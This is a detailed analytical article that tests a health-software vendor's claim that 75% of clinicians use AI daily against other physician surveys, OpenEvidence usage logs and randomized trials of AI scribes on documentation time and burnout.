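A sponsor can tilt a survey without falsifying anything, as the choice of base for the 75% illustrates. The same answers also support the less striking statement that at least 55% of responding clinicians use AI daily. Respondents may also give more favorable answers when they know which company is asking, particularly if they chose its software themselves. The published results don't show whether this happened or, if so, how large the effect was.

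Elation published some results that don't flatter it. In the November 2025 release, 61% of clinicians said Elation's AI was reducing their stress or burnout. In the fall 2026 survey, the figure was 48%. The two groups may not be comparable, but a company that published only good news would have had reason to drop the question.

### In the survey's favor

Elation disclosed more than many companies do. It gave the dates, the number of responses by role, the number of completions and the size of its base, so an outsider can work out that the actual share may be 55% or 67% rather than 75%. Elation could have hidden the missing non-users by publishing only the percentage.

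Elation could have disclosed more. AAPOR's *2026 Code of Ethics* (2026) applies to everyone who does survey research, members or not, and calls for transparency toward the people who use the results. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), with 1,692 physicians, states that it includes some partly finished questionnaires and that each percentage covers the people who answered that question. A similar statement from Elation would show whether all 142 of its AI users finished the survey.

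AI users were the right people to ask for many of the questions. A physician who has never tried an ambient scribe can't report whether it saves her time, and her worries about its errors would be guesses, whereas someone who corrects its drafts every afternoon has seen them. Leaving out non-users therefore does little harm to the results on benefits, trust and accuracy, as long as readers remember that people who tried AI and gave up on it are probably missing too. It causes the most trouble for questions about how many clinicians use AI or whether practices can manage without it.

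## Has daily use really risen from 45% to 75%?

Daily use has probably risen since May 2025, but by less than the 30 percentage points between the two figures. Pennic describes daily use as "up directionally from 45% in May 2025" and adds that the newer survey covered more categories of AI. Yesil leaves out both qualifications. Survey researchers usually call a change directional when they trust its direction but not its size.

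Elation has surveyed its users about AI at least seven times since 2023, but its announcements include a daily-use figure for only two of those surveys.

### Seven surveys

Elation's first survey, announced in December 2023, covered only ambient scribes. Of 229 clinicians, 33% were already trying one and 67% never had, according to Elation Health's *1 in 3 Primary Care Physicians Have Already Tried AI Scribe Tools*. MedCity News' *How AI Scribe Vendors Can Better Meet the Needs of Primary Care* (2023) confirms that all 229 were Elation customers. Elation didn't yet sell its own scribe, so the clinicians trying scribes were using other companies' products, and they were fairly dissatisfied. They wanted automatic orders for labs, imaging and referrals, and notes that were easier to tailor.

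Elation's next two surveys dealt mostly with opinions. Elation Health's *70% of Clinicians Agree on AI's Promise to Increase Efficiencies in Care* reports that in one, probably from 2024, nearly 70% of 156 clinicians agreed that AI could make care more efficient. Elation, which had recently launched Note Assist, reported that in the other, from September 2024, 66% of 100 clinicians said AI had already significantly reduced their administrative burden.

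The daily-use survey came next, in May 2025, with 291 customers. Medical Economics' *Nearly 40% of primary care physicians use AI for daily clinical documentation* (2025) covered the results that July. In November 2025, Elation asked 69 physicians about its own AI features. Fierce Healthcare's *Primary care doctors say AI saves time* describes that survey. Elation then ran its broader survey of 280 clinicians last winter.

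| Survey | Clinicians | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (announced) | 229 | Trying an ambient scribe | 33% were trying one |
| Probably 2024 | 156 | AI's promise and risks | Nearly 70% agreed it could make care more efficient |
| September 2024 | 100 | AI's effects so far | 66% reported much less administrative burden |
| May 2025 | 291 | Daily use | 39.3% in the 2025 release; 45% in the 2026 report |
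| November 2025 | 69 | Effects of Elation's AI features | 61% reported less stress or burnout |
| January–February 2026 | 280 | Any use of AI | More than 65% used it |
| September–October 2026 | 163, with 120 in the base | Daily use | 75% of those in the base |

These results don't form a trend. Two thirds of clinicians said in September 2024 that AI had made a significant difference to their workload, yet eight months later fewer than half used it daily. AI use probably didn't fall in between. The 2024 survey had only 100 respondents, and it may have attracted people already pleased with AI. Clinicians could also say AI had made a significant difference without using it every day.

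In 2023, at most 33% of those 229 clinicians used scribes daily, because the rest had never tried one. The share was probably much lower, since many were still testing them.

### Two figures for May 2025

The 2026 report gives 45% as the starting point for daily use, but *Elation Survey Finds Nearly 40% of Primary Care Physicians Use AI-powered Tools*, which Elation Health published at the time, gives 39.3%. The difference, about 17 of the 291 respondents, is too large to be due to rounding. Neither Pennic's article nor Elation's 2025 announcements explain it.

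The 39.3% and 45% figures may count different things. The press release says clinicians used AI daily "specifically for clinical documentation." If another 17 or so clinicians used it daily only for something else, such as checking drug doses, the total for all purposes would be 45%. This seems the most likely explanation, but it depends on the word "specifically." Elation's blog post, *Nearly 40% of Primary Care Clinicians Now Use AI Daily*, says "particularly," and Medical Economics says "primarily." On either of those readings, 39.3% already includes everyone who used AI daily, so the difference must have another explanation.

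Elation may instead have changed the number of respondents it divided by. The original 39.3% can't be a simple percentage of all 291 respondents, because 114 people would be 39.2% and 115 would be 39.5%. It could be 114 out of 290, if one person skipped the question. The same 114 people would be 45% of about 253 respondents, a total Elation could have reached by dropping unfinished questionnaires, for example.

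It is less likely that Elation dropped the non-users to match its 2026 method. If it had, there would have been only about 37 non-users, and about 87% of its clinicians would have been using AI in May 2025, compared with a little over 65% the following winter.

The 45% could also come from a different survey, since the July 2025 press release doesn't say when Elation collected the answers, or it could be a mistake.

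### Putting both years on the same basis

The 2025 figure appears to cover everyone who answered, whether or not they used AI. Elation mentioned no filter in its 2025 announcements, and only 59% of respondents felt positive or very positive about AI. Another 24% were neutral, and the remaining 17% were presumably negative or gave no opinion.

The 75% figure, by contrast, leaves out non-users. Including them lowers it to between 55% and 67%. The table compares these estimates with both figures for 2025.

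| Daily use in fall 2026 | Rise from 45% | Rise from 39.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 75%: AI users only, as published | 30 points | 36 points |
| 67%: clinicians who finished, if they finished at the overall rate | 22 points | 28 points |
| 60%: clinicians who finished, if they were no likelier than office staff to use AI | 15 points | 21 points |
| 55%: all clinicians who responded, if nobody outside the base used AI daily | 10 points | 16 points |

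Measured from Elation's own starting point of 45%, the increase is between a third and three quarters of the reported 30 points. The best row to use depends partly on whether all 291 respondents in 2025 finished the survey. The 60% and 67% estimates are the closer match if they did, and the 55% estimate is closer if some quit partway through.

The smallest of these increases, 10 points, is only just larger than chance could produce. The standard error is about 3.9 points for the 55% and 2.9 points for the 45%, which makes the standard error of the difference 4.9 points (the square root of the sum of their squares). The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from just under 1 point to about 20 for the 10-point rise, and from about 12 to 32 for the 22-point rise. As with the earlier intervals, the real uncertainty is greater.

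The reverse approach is to estimate the 2025 figure among AI users alone. In early 2026, about 65% of the clinicians in Elation's survey used AI at all. If the share was no higher in May 2025, the 45% who used it daily made up at least 69% of AI users, so the rise to 75% is at most 6 points. With 39.3% as the starting figure instead of 45%, the rise is at most 15 points.

This estimate mixes different samples, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But it suggests most of the growth came from more clinicians taking up AI, rather than from occasional users becoming daily ones. The published comparison can't separate these two causes.

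### A broader question and new customers

Pennic doesn't list the categories of AI that Elation added in 2026. Suppose a physician types her own notes but has asked a chatbot about drug doses every morning since early 2025. If Elation's 2025 survey asked only about documentation, she wouldn't have counted as a daily user, but she would in the 2026 survey. Counting physicians like her would raise the percentage even though their habits hadn't changed.

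About 30 of the 291 clinicians would have to be uncounted daily users to account for a 10-point rise, and about 65 to account for a 22-point rise. At 45% daily use, roughly 160 of the 291 did not count as daily users. It is conceivable that 30 of those 160 used AI daily, but 65 is hard to believe, given that only 22% of the physicians in Doximity's spring 2025 survey used AI to search the medical literature.

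Some of the extra use counted by the broader question is real growth, though, because tools such as Clinical Insights hadn't launched in May 2025. Repeating the old question word for word would have allowed a more direct comparison but might have missed clinicians who now use AI every day to read charts.

Elation's customers have also changed. The company claimed 36,000 clinicians in its July 2025 press release and more than 50,000 "clinical users" by April 2026. The new label may explain part of the increase, since the number of patients grew much more slowly, from 20 million to 24 million. But practices that joined in the past year did so while Elation was advertising its AI heavily, and they may have been unusually interested in it. Their arrival could raise the rate of daily use even if no long-standing customer used AI more.

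Elation could separate these effects by following the same clinicians over time. Nothing it has published shows whether anyone answered both surveys.

Still, some growth is nearly certain. The AMA, which has repeated its survey since 2023, found that the share of physicians using AI professionally had doubled by early 2026, and that the average number of uses had risen from 1.1 to 2.3. A rise in daily use of 10 to 20 points seems the most reasonable estimate for Elation's clinicians. A rise of 30 points is possible, but only with the lower starting figure, a high estimate for 2026 and little effect from the broader question.

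### Does accuracy matter less to clinicians now?

The share of clinicians who said accuracy and reliability mattered most when choosing an AI tool fell from 59% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Chance would rarely produce a drop this large in samples of this size, but the two surveys offered different answer options.

In 2025, Elation published four answers, which add up to 100%: accuracy and reliability (59%), workflow integration and ease of use (22%), efficiency and time savings (13%), and cost (6%). Control over the AI's decisions wasn't among them. In 2026, 18% of clinicians chose control, and at least some of them would probably have chosen accuracy if control hadn't been an option. For example, a clinician worried about a wrong dose in a draft might choose accuracy from the 2025 list but control from the 2026 list.

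If the 18% had been spread across the other 2026 answers in proportion to their popularity, accuracy would have received 55% (45 divided by 82), which is 4 points below the 2025 figure and well within the range of chance. If all of them had chosen accuracy, it would have reached 63%, higher than in 2025. The other answers may also have changed. Accuracy, control and speed account for 78% of clinicians in 2026, and Pennic doesn't say what the other 22% chose.

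The respondents also differ, because the 2026 figure covers only AI users. In the 2023 survey, clinicians who were holding off on scribes cited doubts about accuracy as one reason. If that was still true in 2025, including non-users that year would have raised the share of respondents concerned about accuracy, and leaving them out in 2026 would lower it even if nobody had changed their mind.

Accuracy came first by a wide margin in both years. Efficiency was the only other answer that stayed much the same, with 13% putting it first in 2025 and 15% in 2026.

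## Do other surveys and records of use agree?

Other surveys find a rate of daily use close to Elation's 75% among physicians who already use AI, but about half among all physicians.

The table compares Elation's result with figures from Doximity, the AMA, Heidi and Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*. The Doximity figures include those from the newer survey that Vaidya covered. Each sponsor defined AI use differently.

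| Sponsor | Dates | Sample | Who is counted | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elation Health | September–October 2026 | 120 clinicians | AI users only | Using AI every day | 75% |
| Doximity, first round | March–April 2025 | 3,151 physicians in both rounds together | All physicians | Using AI in practice at least daily | 30%* |
| Doximity, second round | November 2025–January 2026 | As above | All physicians | As above | 47%* |
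| Doximity, reported by Vaidya | Published November 12, 2026 | US physicians | All physicians | Using AI daily | More than half |
| AMA | January 15–February 2, 2026 | 1,692 physicians, of whom 1,342 answered this question | All who answered | Using at least one of 17 applications, however often | 72% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 2026 | Doctors | All doctors | Using generative AI at work once a day or more | 52% |
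| Heidi | May 2026 | 1,823 clinicians in 25 countries | All clinicians | Using AI daily or several times a week | 86% |

Each starred figure is the share of physicians who use AI multiplied by the share of those users who use it daily. All the sponsors except the AMA sell AI tools to clinicians.

### The closest comparison

Doximity says that more than 85% of US physicians are members, so its survey could reach far more of the profession than Elation's. Members didn't need experience with AI to take part. Doximity still warns that its respondents may not represent physicians in general.

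In the second round, 63% of physicians used AI in their practice, and 74% of those users did so at least daily. That is almost the same as Elation's 75%, which also excludes non-users. Among all physicians in the second round, 47% used AI at least daily (0.63 × 0.74).

Doximity itself reports that 37% of all physicians use AI daily, but that figure combines the two rounds and so includes answers from spring 2025. Some reports of the 74% figure omit which group of physicians it covers. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that 74% of physicians now use AI daily, which is 27 points too high.

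Family physicians are the best match for Elation's customers. In Doximity's report, 58% of family physicians used AI, about 51% used it daily (88% of users), and 29% used it several times a day (half of users).

The 51% is probably out of date, because it also seems to combine both rounds. Neurology had the highest adoption of any specialty, at 64%, and several others were in the 50s, so the specialties could hardly average the 63% that Doximity found in the second round alone. Among all physicians, daily use in the second round was 10 points above the combined figure. If the same was true of family medicine, about 60% of family physicians were using AI daily by January 2026. That is in the middle of the 55% to 67% estimated for the clinicians who responded to Elation.

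The two surveys agree less well on daily use. Among AI users only, 88% of Doximity's family physicians used it daily, compared with 75% of Elation's clinicians, and chance alone doesn't easily explain the gap. Elation's group also includes nurse practitioners, physician assistants and probably other kinds of physician. The two companies may also have defined AI users differently. Ten of Elation's 120 clinicians use AI less than once a week, and a physician who uses it that rarely might well tell Doximity that she doesn't currently use it in her practice. Without those ten, Elation's figure would be 82%.

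The share of all physicians using AI daily rose from 30% to 47% between Doximity's two survey rounds, which were about nine months apart. If AI users in the second round had been no more likely to use it daily than those in the first, daily use would have reached only 40%. Growth in the share of physicians using AI therefore accounts for about 10 of the 17 points, and more frequent use accounts for the rest. Elation's figures suggested a similar pattern.

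The November 2026 survey found that more than half of physicians use AI daily. This must be a share of all physicians, since nearly three quarters of AI users already used it daily the previous winter. The increase looks modest. At the earlier pace, daily use would have passed 60% by the fall, and a company with that result would probably have put "six in ten" in its headline. Growth may have slowed, or the second round's figure may have been a little too high.

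As recently as the fall of 2024, only half of the primary care clinicians in a survey of 1,267 had ever used AI at work, according to Rock Health's *AI Is in the Doctor's Bag*. Rock Health, a digital health research and advisory firm, ran the survey with the American Academy of Family Physicians. About 32% of respondents had used AI for clerical tasks such as writing notes. Waldren (2025), in *Survey*, puts daily users at half of these clerical users, or 16% of all respondents. Some others may have used AI daily only for clinical questions, so total daily use was probably somewhat higher.

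### The AMA's two figures

In its survey, the AMA gave physicians a list of 17 applications, such as chart summaries and translation, and asked which they currently incorporate into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one, 19% reported none, and 9% were uncertain which applications their practice offers. The 72% figure appears in the AMA's own chart, although the survey is the source of a widely quoted claim that 81% of physicians use AI.

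The AMA adds the 72% and the 9% together and labels the total "any awareness or use." The label is accurate but a little odd, since not knowing what one's practice offers is a weak form of awareness. The executive summary of the same report drops the label and states that over 80% of physicians currently use AI professionally, and the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* makes the same claim. But a physician who can't say which tools her hospital provides may well use none of them.

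In the AMA's 2023 survey, which had no separate category for uncertain physicians, 38% reported using at least one application. The comparable figure for 2026 is 72%, slightly less than the doubling the AMA describes. The list of applications also grew from 15 to 17, which may have picked up a few physicians whom the older list would have missed.

Neither AMA figure measures daily use at work, though 35% of physicians told the AMA that they use AI daily outside work. Doximity's second round overlapped with the AMA's survey, so we can use its results to make a rough estimate for work. If 74% of the AMA's AI users were daily users, as in Doximity's survey, that would be 53% of all the physicians the AMA surveyed. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the AMA's list of 17 applications reminds people of tools they rarely open, and so counts more occasional users than Doximity's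 question did.

The most common use of AI on the list was summarizing research and standards of care, reported by 39% of physicians, up from 13% in 2024. Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes followed at 30%, and billing codes, charts or visit notes at 28%. Doximity also found literature search slightly ahead of ambient scribes.

### Wolters Kluwer and Heidi

In a Wolters Kluwer survey, 52% of doctors said they use generative AI at work at least once a day, another 22% said at least weekly, and 9% said never. Among doctors who use it at all, 57% do so daily, well below the 75% that Elation reports. The main reason for the gap is probably that Wolters Kluwer's users include doctors who use AI only a few times a year.

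The surveys differ much more on non-users than on daily users. The share of physicians who don't use AI at work is 9% in the Wolters Kluwer survey, 19% in the AMA's (28% with the uncertain group), and 37% in the second round of Doximity's. Daily use differs by only five percentage points between the Wolters Kluwer and Doximity surveys. A doctor who tried a chatbot twice last spring could reasonably answer as a user or a non-user, depending on how the question is worded, but one who records every visit with an ambient scribe is clearly a user. Daily use among all clinicians is therefore more reliable for comparing surveys than either the share who use AI at all or the share of users who do so daily.

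Wolters Kluwer's growth figures are harder to accept. The share of doctors who had never used AI at work fell from 43% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the share using it several times a day rose from 10% to 38%. Doximity found a much smaller drop in non-use over a similar period, from 53% to 37%. Some of Wolters Kluwer's increase may come from surveying a different mix of doctors in 2026.

Heidi's 86% is the highest figure in the table but the least informative about daily use, because it combines clinicians who use AI daily with those who use it several times a week. Elation's most comparable result is that 92% of AI-using clinicians use it at least weekly. Heidi also reports that 57% of clinicians consider AI a routine part of practice. This is closer to the other surveys' figures for daily use, though clinicians can consider a tool routine without using it every day.

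### What the logs show

Usage logs avoid nonresponse and errors in self-reporting. The largest set studied so far comes from OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions and links to its sources. It is free to clinicians and makes its money from drug and medical device advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Users sign up with the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers, so researchers can verify who they are.

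JAMA published *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, by Patel, Finlayson, Liu-Hass and colleagues, on October 15, 2026. Harvard Medical School researchers led the study with colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital, and the school summarized it in *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. An earlier study, *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Patel, Liu and Jena, 2025), had only data on internet searches and website traffic.

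Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a new study of 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who asked about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users grew from 355 in the first month to 703,265 in the last, or 74% of everyone who had used the service over the two and a half years. The average user asked 18 questions a month at the start and 39.5 at the end.

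The researchers also used a language model to sort a sample of the questions by purpose. The sample contained 38.8 million questions, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, drug information 14.1%, and diagnosis 13.9%. Many questions were about another specialty, from 35% of oncologists' questions to 88% of emergency physicians'.

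Primary care physicians are among the heaviest users. For each specialty, the researchers calculated a use ratio, which compares its share of use on the platform with its share of the physician workforce. A ratio of 1 means that a specialty uses the service as much as its size would predict. Yesil (2026), in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*, lists these results:

| Specialty | Use ratio |
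|---|---|
| Oncology and hematology | 2.00 |
| Internal medicine | 1.88 |
| Family medicine | 1.80 |
| Radiology | 0.24 |
| Orthopedics | 0.24 |
| Ophthalmology | 0.23 |

The 1.80 for family physicians probably reflects how many questions they ask OpenEvidence as well as how many of them use it. If about two thirds of US physicians use the service, as EMARKETER reports, a specialty's share of users could be at most 1.5 times its share of the workforce, even if every member used it, so the number of users alone can't explain the ratio. Family physicians may be only somewhat more likely than other physicians to use OpenEvidence but ask it considerably more questions.

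Career stage made an even larger difference, with a ratio of 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation. In Elation's survey last winter, 70% of respondents had practiced for 11 years or more, so its clinicians may use this kind of tool less than primary care clinicians as a whole. Doximity's survey suggests a smaller effect, since 57% of physicians in their 30s and 40s used AI, compared with 55% of those in their 50s.

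### From questions to daily use

The published accounts of the study don't give the share of clinicians who use OpenEvidence every day. Physicians asked an average of 37.1 questions per active month, or slightly fewer than two per working day, but their use may have been very uneven. If a fifth of the physicians asked 150 questions a month and the rest asked nine, the average would be about the same, and most physicians would go days without opening the tool.

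The logs suggest that roughly half of all US physicians asked OpenEvidence something in June 2026, if two thirds have ever used it and 74% of those were active that month. Ambient scribes, general chatbots and AI features inside EHRs add more users and more frequent use, so it is plausible that half of physicians use some form of AI daily, although one service's logs can't prove it.

Logs also help check company claims. Boing Boing reported in May that clinicians had consulted OpenEvidence during nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. The study's figures for June, 703,265 users asking 39.5 questions each, come to about 28 million questions. The 27 million is therefore almost certainly a count of questions rather than encounters. The two counts would match only if nearly every question concerned a different patient, but clinicians often ask follow-up questions, and only 51.9%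 of questions concerned clinical decisions.

OpenEvidence's logs don't cover clinicians' use of other tools, or clinicians who never signed up. They record that a physician asked about a drug dose, but not whether the answer was correct or whether she followed it. Yesil's title claims that 950,000 clinicians "rely on" AI for treatment decisions, which goes beyond the data. The figure counts everyone who asked at least one question of any kind, and a third of physicians' questions were about treatment. Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company, as noted in *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss physicians. These ties are a reason to treat the paper's interpretation with care, though they don't make the counts wrong.

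Clinicians appear to use AI chart tools less often than OpenEvidence, based on logs from inside EHRs. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers one health system's AI tool for searching and summarizing charts. The tool's 1,084 attending physicians ran an average of 28.3 tasks each over more than 29 days, and about half of the tasks were summaries or syntheses. OpenEvidence's physicians asked more questions than that in a single month. Nurse practitioners and similar clinicians used the chart tool slightly less than physicians did, but nurse practitioners and physician assistants used OpenEvidence more. Their presence in Elation's sample could therefore have raised or lowered its result.

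A survey of enthusiastic early users at one European hospital would have greatly overstated daily use of an AI assistant across the hospital. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot there in which 64% of 28 physicians used the assistant daily. The group had 482 conversations with it, or about 17 per physician. The hospital then opened the assistant to everyone, and 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months. That is about three per user per month, or somewhat more if many started late. Even so, more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly.

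### How many primary care clinicians use AI daily?

Among US physicians as a whole, the evidence suggests that about half use AI. Doximity's second round found 47%, Wolters Kluwer's survey found 52%, and Doximity's November 2026 survey found more than half.

AI use in primary care is probably above that average. In Doximity's combined rounds, 51% of family physicians used AI daily, compared with 37% of all physicians. OpenEvidence's logs also show heavy use in family and internal medicine. The share among family physicians may have reached 60% by January 2026, and the share among clinicians who responded to Elation's survey was most likely between 55% and 67% that fall.

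Nonresponse bias could make all these survey results too high, even when they are combined. One small survey had a high enough response rate to limit this bias. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* reports answers from 54 of 70 clinicians (77%) on a hospital medicine team in August and September 2025. Of those 54, 36 used AI in their clinical work. Even if none of the 16 who didn't answer used it, the share would be 51%, slightly above the 47% that Doximity had found that spring. Interest in the topic therefore can't have inflated the result by much, though the survey covered only one academic hospital and asked about any use.

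The sources support a range of about 50% to 65% for daily AI use among US primary care clinicians in late 2026. The figure could be in the high 40s if the surveys mostly reached enthusiasts. Reaching 75% would take faster growth during 2026 than Doximity's November survey suggests. Among primary care clinicians who already use AI, though, 75% daily use is unsurprising and may be a little low.

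## Does AI give clinicians time back and reduce burnout?

AI saves clinicians time, but far less than Elation claims. The best estimate for primary care is about 27 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled visits, while Elation advertises savings of two hours a day. Clinicians who use AI also tend to report less exhaustion, even in some studies where the tool saved them almost no time.

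### Elation's two hours a day

In Elation's November 2025 survey of 69 physicians, 76% said its AI features helped them provide better care. The share who said the features saved significant time was 61%, the same as the figure for stress. Elation Health put the time saved at more than two hours a day. Some physicians probably skipped questions, since no whole number out of 69 rounds to 76%. In a group this small, chance alone could move the 61% by nearly 12 points in either direction.

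The two hours seem to come from a different set of answers. In Elation's pooled 2024 and 2025 surveys, 80% of clinicians using its AI said it saved them time, and the average saving was 12 minutes a visit. At that rate, a clinician would need ten visits a day to save two hours. One who sees 20 patients would save four hours, which is hard to believe. It also isn't clear whether the average covers all users or only the 80% who reported saving time. If it covers only the 80%, and the others saved nothing, the average for all users is a little under 10 minutes.

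Clinicians estimated all of these minutes themselves. Ashley Rogers, Elation's chief product officer, told Fierce Healthcare that the survey "quantified time savings," unlike studies of scribes that mainly look at burnout. But it is hard to know how long you would have spent on a note you didn't have to write. In another Elation Health survey, 65% of clinicians using Note Assist with Actions reported saving 5 to 30 minutes per patient, though many visits are shorter than 30 minutes.

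Twelve minutes is also more than some physicians spend writing a whole note. In a trial at UCLA, physicians took about four and a half minutes to write a note before they had a scribe, so even a perfect scribe couldn't have saved them more than that per note. Elation's figure covers its whole platform, including orders, medication lists and forms, and its customers may write longer notes than UCLA's physicians. Those differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

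### What the randomized trials found

In late 2025, NEJM AI published two trials in which researchers randomly chose which clinicians got an AI scribe and used EHR logs to measure the time clinicians spent on notes. Random assignment makes the clinicians with and without a scribe similar at the start.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, divided 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA into three groups for two months. One group received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, one received a competing scribe, Nabla, and one worked as usual. Time per note fell 9.5% more with Nabla than in the group that worked as usual, but DAX made no clear difference.

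UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians with Nabla spent 41 seconds less on each note than before, while physicians in the usual-care group spent 18 seconds less. Nabla's net effect was therefore about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits.

The UCLA physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of their visits, which dilutes the result. If the whole effect came from the visits where they used Nabla, it saved them a little under 80 seconds each time.

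The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, was smaller but closer to primary care. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes 66 clinicians, 54 of them in family medicine, internal medicine or pediatrics. All 66 eventually received an AI scribe called Abridge, but they started in three randomly assigned waves, six weeks apart. Those still waiting served as the comparison group.

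Clinicians using Abridge spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They typically saw about 50 patients a week, or ten a day, so the scribe saved roughly two minutes a visit. The typical clinician used it for 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA, which probably explains much of the difference between the two trials' results.

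*The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) is the trial closest in setting to Elation's customers, but also the least conclusive. It randomly assigned 45 volunteers in community-based primary care to DAX or their usual methods. On visits for a specific problem, the seven who used DAX most saved 1.4 minutes per visit, but with so few people, the saving could easily be due to chance.

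In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke try two scribes in random order. Burnout scores fell with both. Because every clinician had a scribe throughout, the trial is better evidence of how the two products compare with each other than of how either compares with having no scribe.

| Trial | Clinicians | Comparison | Effect on time in notes (95% confidence interval) | Effect on exhaustion or burnout (95% confidence interval) |
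|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 238 in three groups | Usual care | 9.5% less (1.8% to 17.2% less) | Exhaustion 0.23 lower on a 0–4 scale (0.46 lower to 0.01 higher) |
| UCLA, DAX | Same trial | Usual care | 1.7% less (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | Exhaustion 0.32 lower on the same scale (0.08 to 0.55 lower) |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | 66 | Clinicians still waiting | 22 minutes a day less (10 to 33 less) | Burnout 0.44 lower on a 1–5 scale (0.25 to 0.62 lower) |
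| STREAMLINE, DAX | 45 | Usual methods | 1.4 minutes a visit less for the seven heaviest users; not significant | Not reported |
| Duke, two scribes | 160 | The other scribe | 3.2 minutes a day between the products (1.5 to 4.9) | Lower with both, no meaningful difference between them |

For Nabla, the interval in the table means a saving of about 5 to 46 seconds on a four-and-a-half-minute note. None of the named products is Elation's, so Note Assist could save more or less time. Elation could measure this from its own logs, ideally after giving the scribe to a random half of the practices that want it.

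The burnout results are more encouraging. At UCLA, scores on a broader questionnaire about burnout and working conditions improved by about 7% with either scribe. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35% with a scribe, but their professional fulfillment hardly rose.

### Primary care in five health systems

The largest study with a comparison group, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, appeared in JAMA in April 2026. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five US academic institutions. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same period. If time on notes falls by 20 minutes among clinicians with a scribe and by 5 minutes among the rest, the estimated effect of the scribe is a 15-minute reduction.

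Across all specialties, the scribes saved 16.0 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3). Primary care clinicians saved more, as the last column of this table shows.

| Primary care, per eight scheduled hours | Change with a scribe | Change without one | Estimated effect of the scribe (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 14 minutes less | 11 minutes more | 26.9 minutes less (22.1 to 31.7 less) |
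| All work in the EHR | 44 minutes less | 28 minutes less | 25.0 minutes less (16.9 to 33.1 less) |
| EHR work outside scheduled hours | 14 minutes less | 4 minutes less | 3.4 minutes less (10.2 less to 3.4 more) |

The two middle columns show raw changes, converted here from hours. The last column is adjusted for the month, differences between clinicians and, usually, the number of visits, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the middle columns.

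Documentation time grew among the primary care clinicians without a scribe, so part of the 27 minutes is extra work that clinicians with a scribe avoided. Someone with a scribe might notice a saving of only about 14 minutes. Total EHR time, by contrast, fell in both groups, by 44 minutes with a scribe and 28 minutes without one. Without a comparison group, the full 44 minutes would have looked like the scribe's effect.

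Before they had a scribe, these primary care clinicians spent about three hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Saving two hours, as Elation claims, would eliminate two thirds of that time. Spread over Elation's ten visits, the 27 minutes come to 2.7 minutes a visit, compared with 12 minutes for the two hours Elation claims.

Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time*, misreports the 16 minutes as a saving per encounter. At 16 visits a day, that would be more than four hours, longer than these clinicians spent on all their documentation.

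Some clinicians probably save more than 27 minutes. The study counted everyone who received a scribe, whether or not they used it, and only 32% used it in at least half of their visits. Across all specialties, these frequent users saved 27.3 minutes of documentation, compared with 9.8 minutes for the rest. Frequent users in primary care may well save more than 27.3 minutes, but Rotenstein and colleagues don't report results for that group.

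Results may also differ in independent practices. The clinicians in the study averaged only about 20 visits a week, since many academic physicians also teach or do research. A family physician with a full schedule writes more notes, so a scribe could save her more time. But she may already keep her notes short to get through the day, which would leave less time to save.

### Burnout before and after

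Several large studies surveyed clinicians about burnout before and after they received an AI scribe, without a comparison group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covers six US health systems and found that the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study also reports this as 74% lower odds of burnout, which is easy to misread because the share fell by only about a quarter. Another study followed more than 1,400 clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare. Burnout fell from 51% to 29% among participating physicians, according to UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*.

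These drops probably overstate what a scribe would do for the average clinician. Clinicians volunteered for the six-system study, and *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* warns that those who choose to use a scribe may differ fundamentally from those who don't. A physician who spends every evening on notes has more reason to sign up, and more to gain, than a colleague who finishes by five. People may also volunteer when work is at its worst, and some would have felt better a month later anyway.

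Missing answers can make a drop look larger too. Suppose 50 of 100 clinicians are burned out when a study starts, and 20 of those 50 are too busy or too annoyed with the tool to answer the second survey. If everyone else answers and nobody's condition has changed, measured burnout falls from 50% to 37.5%.

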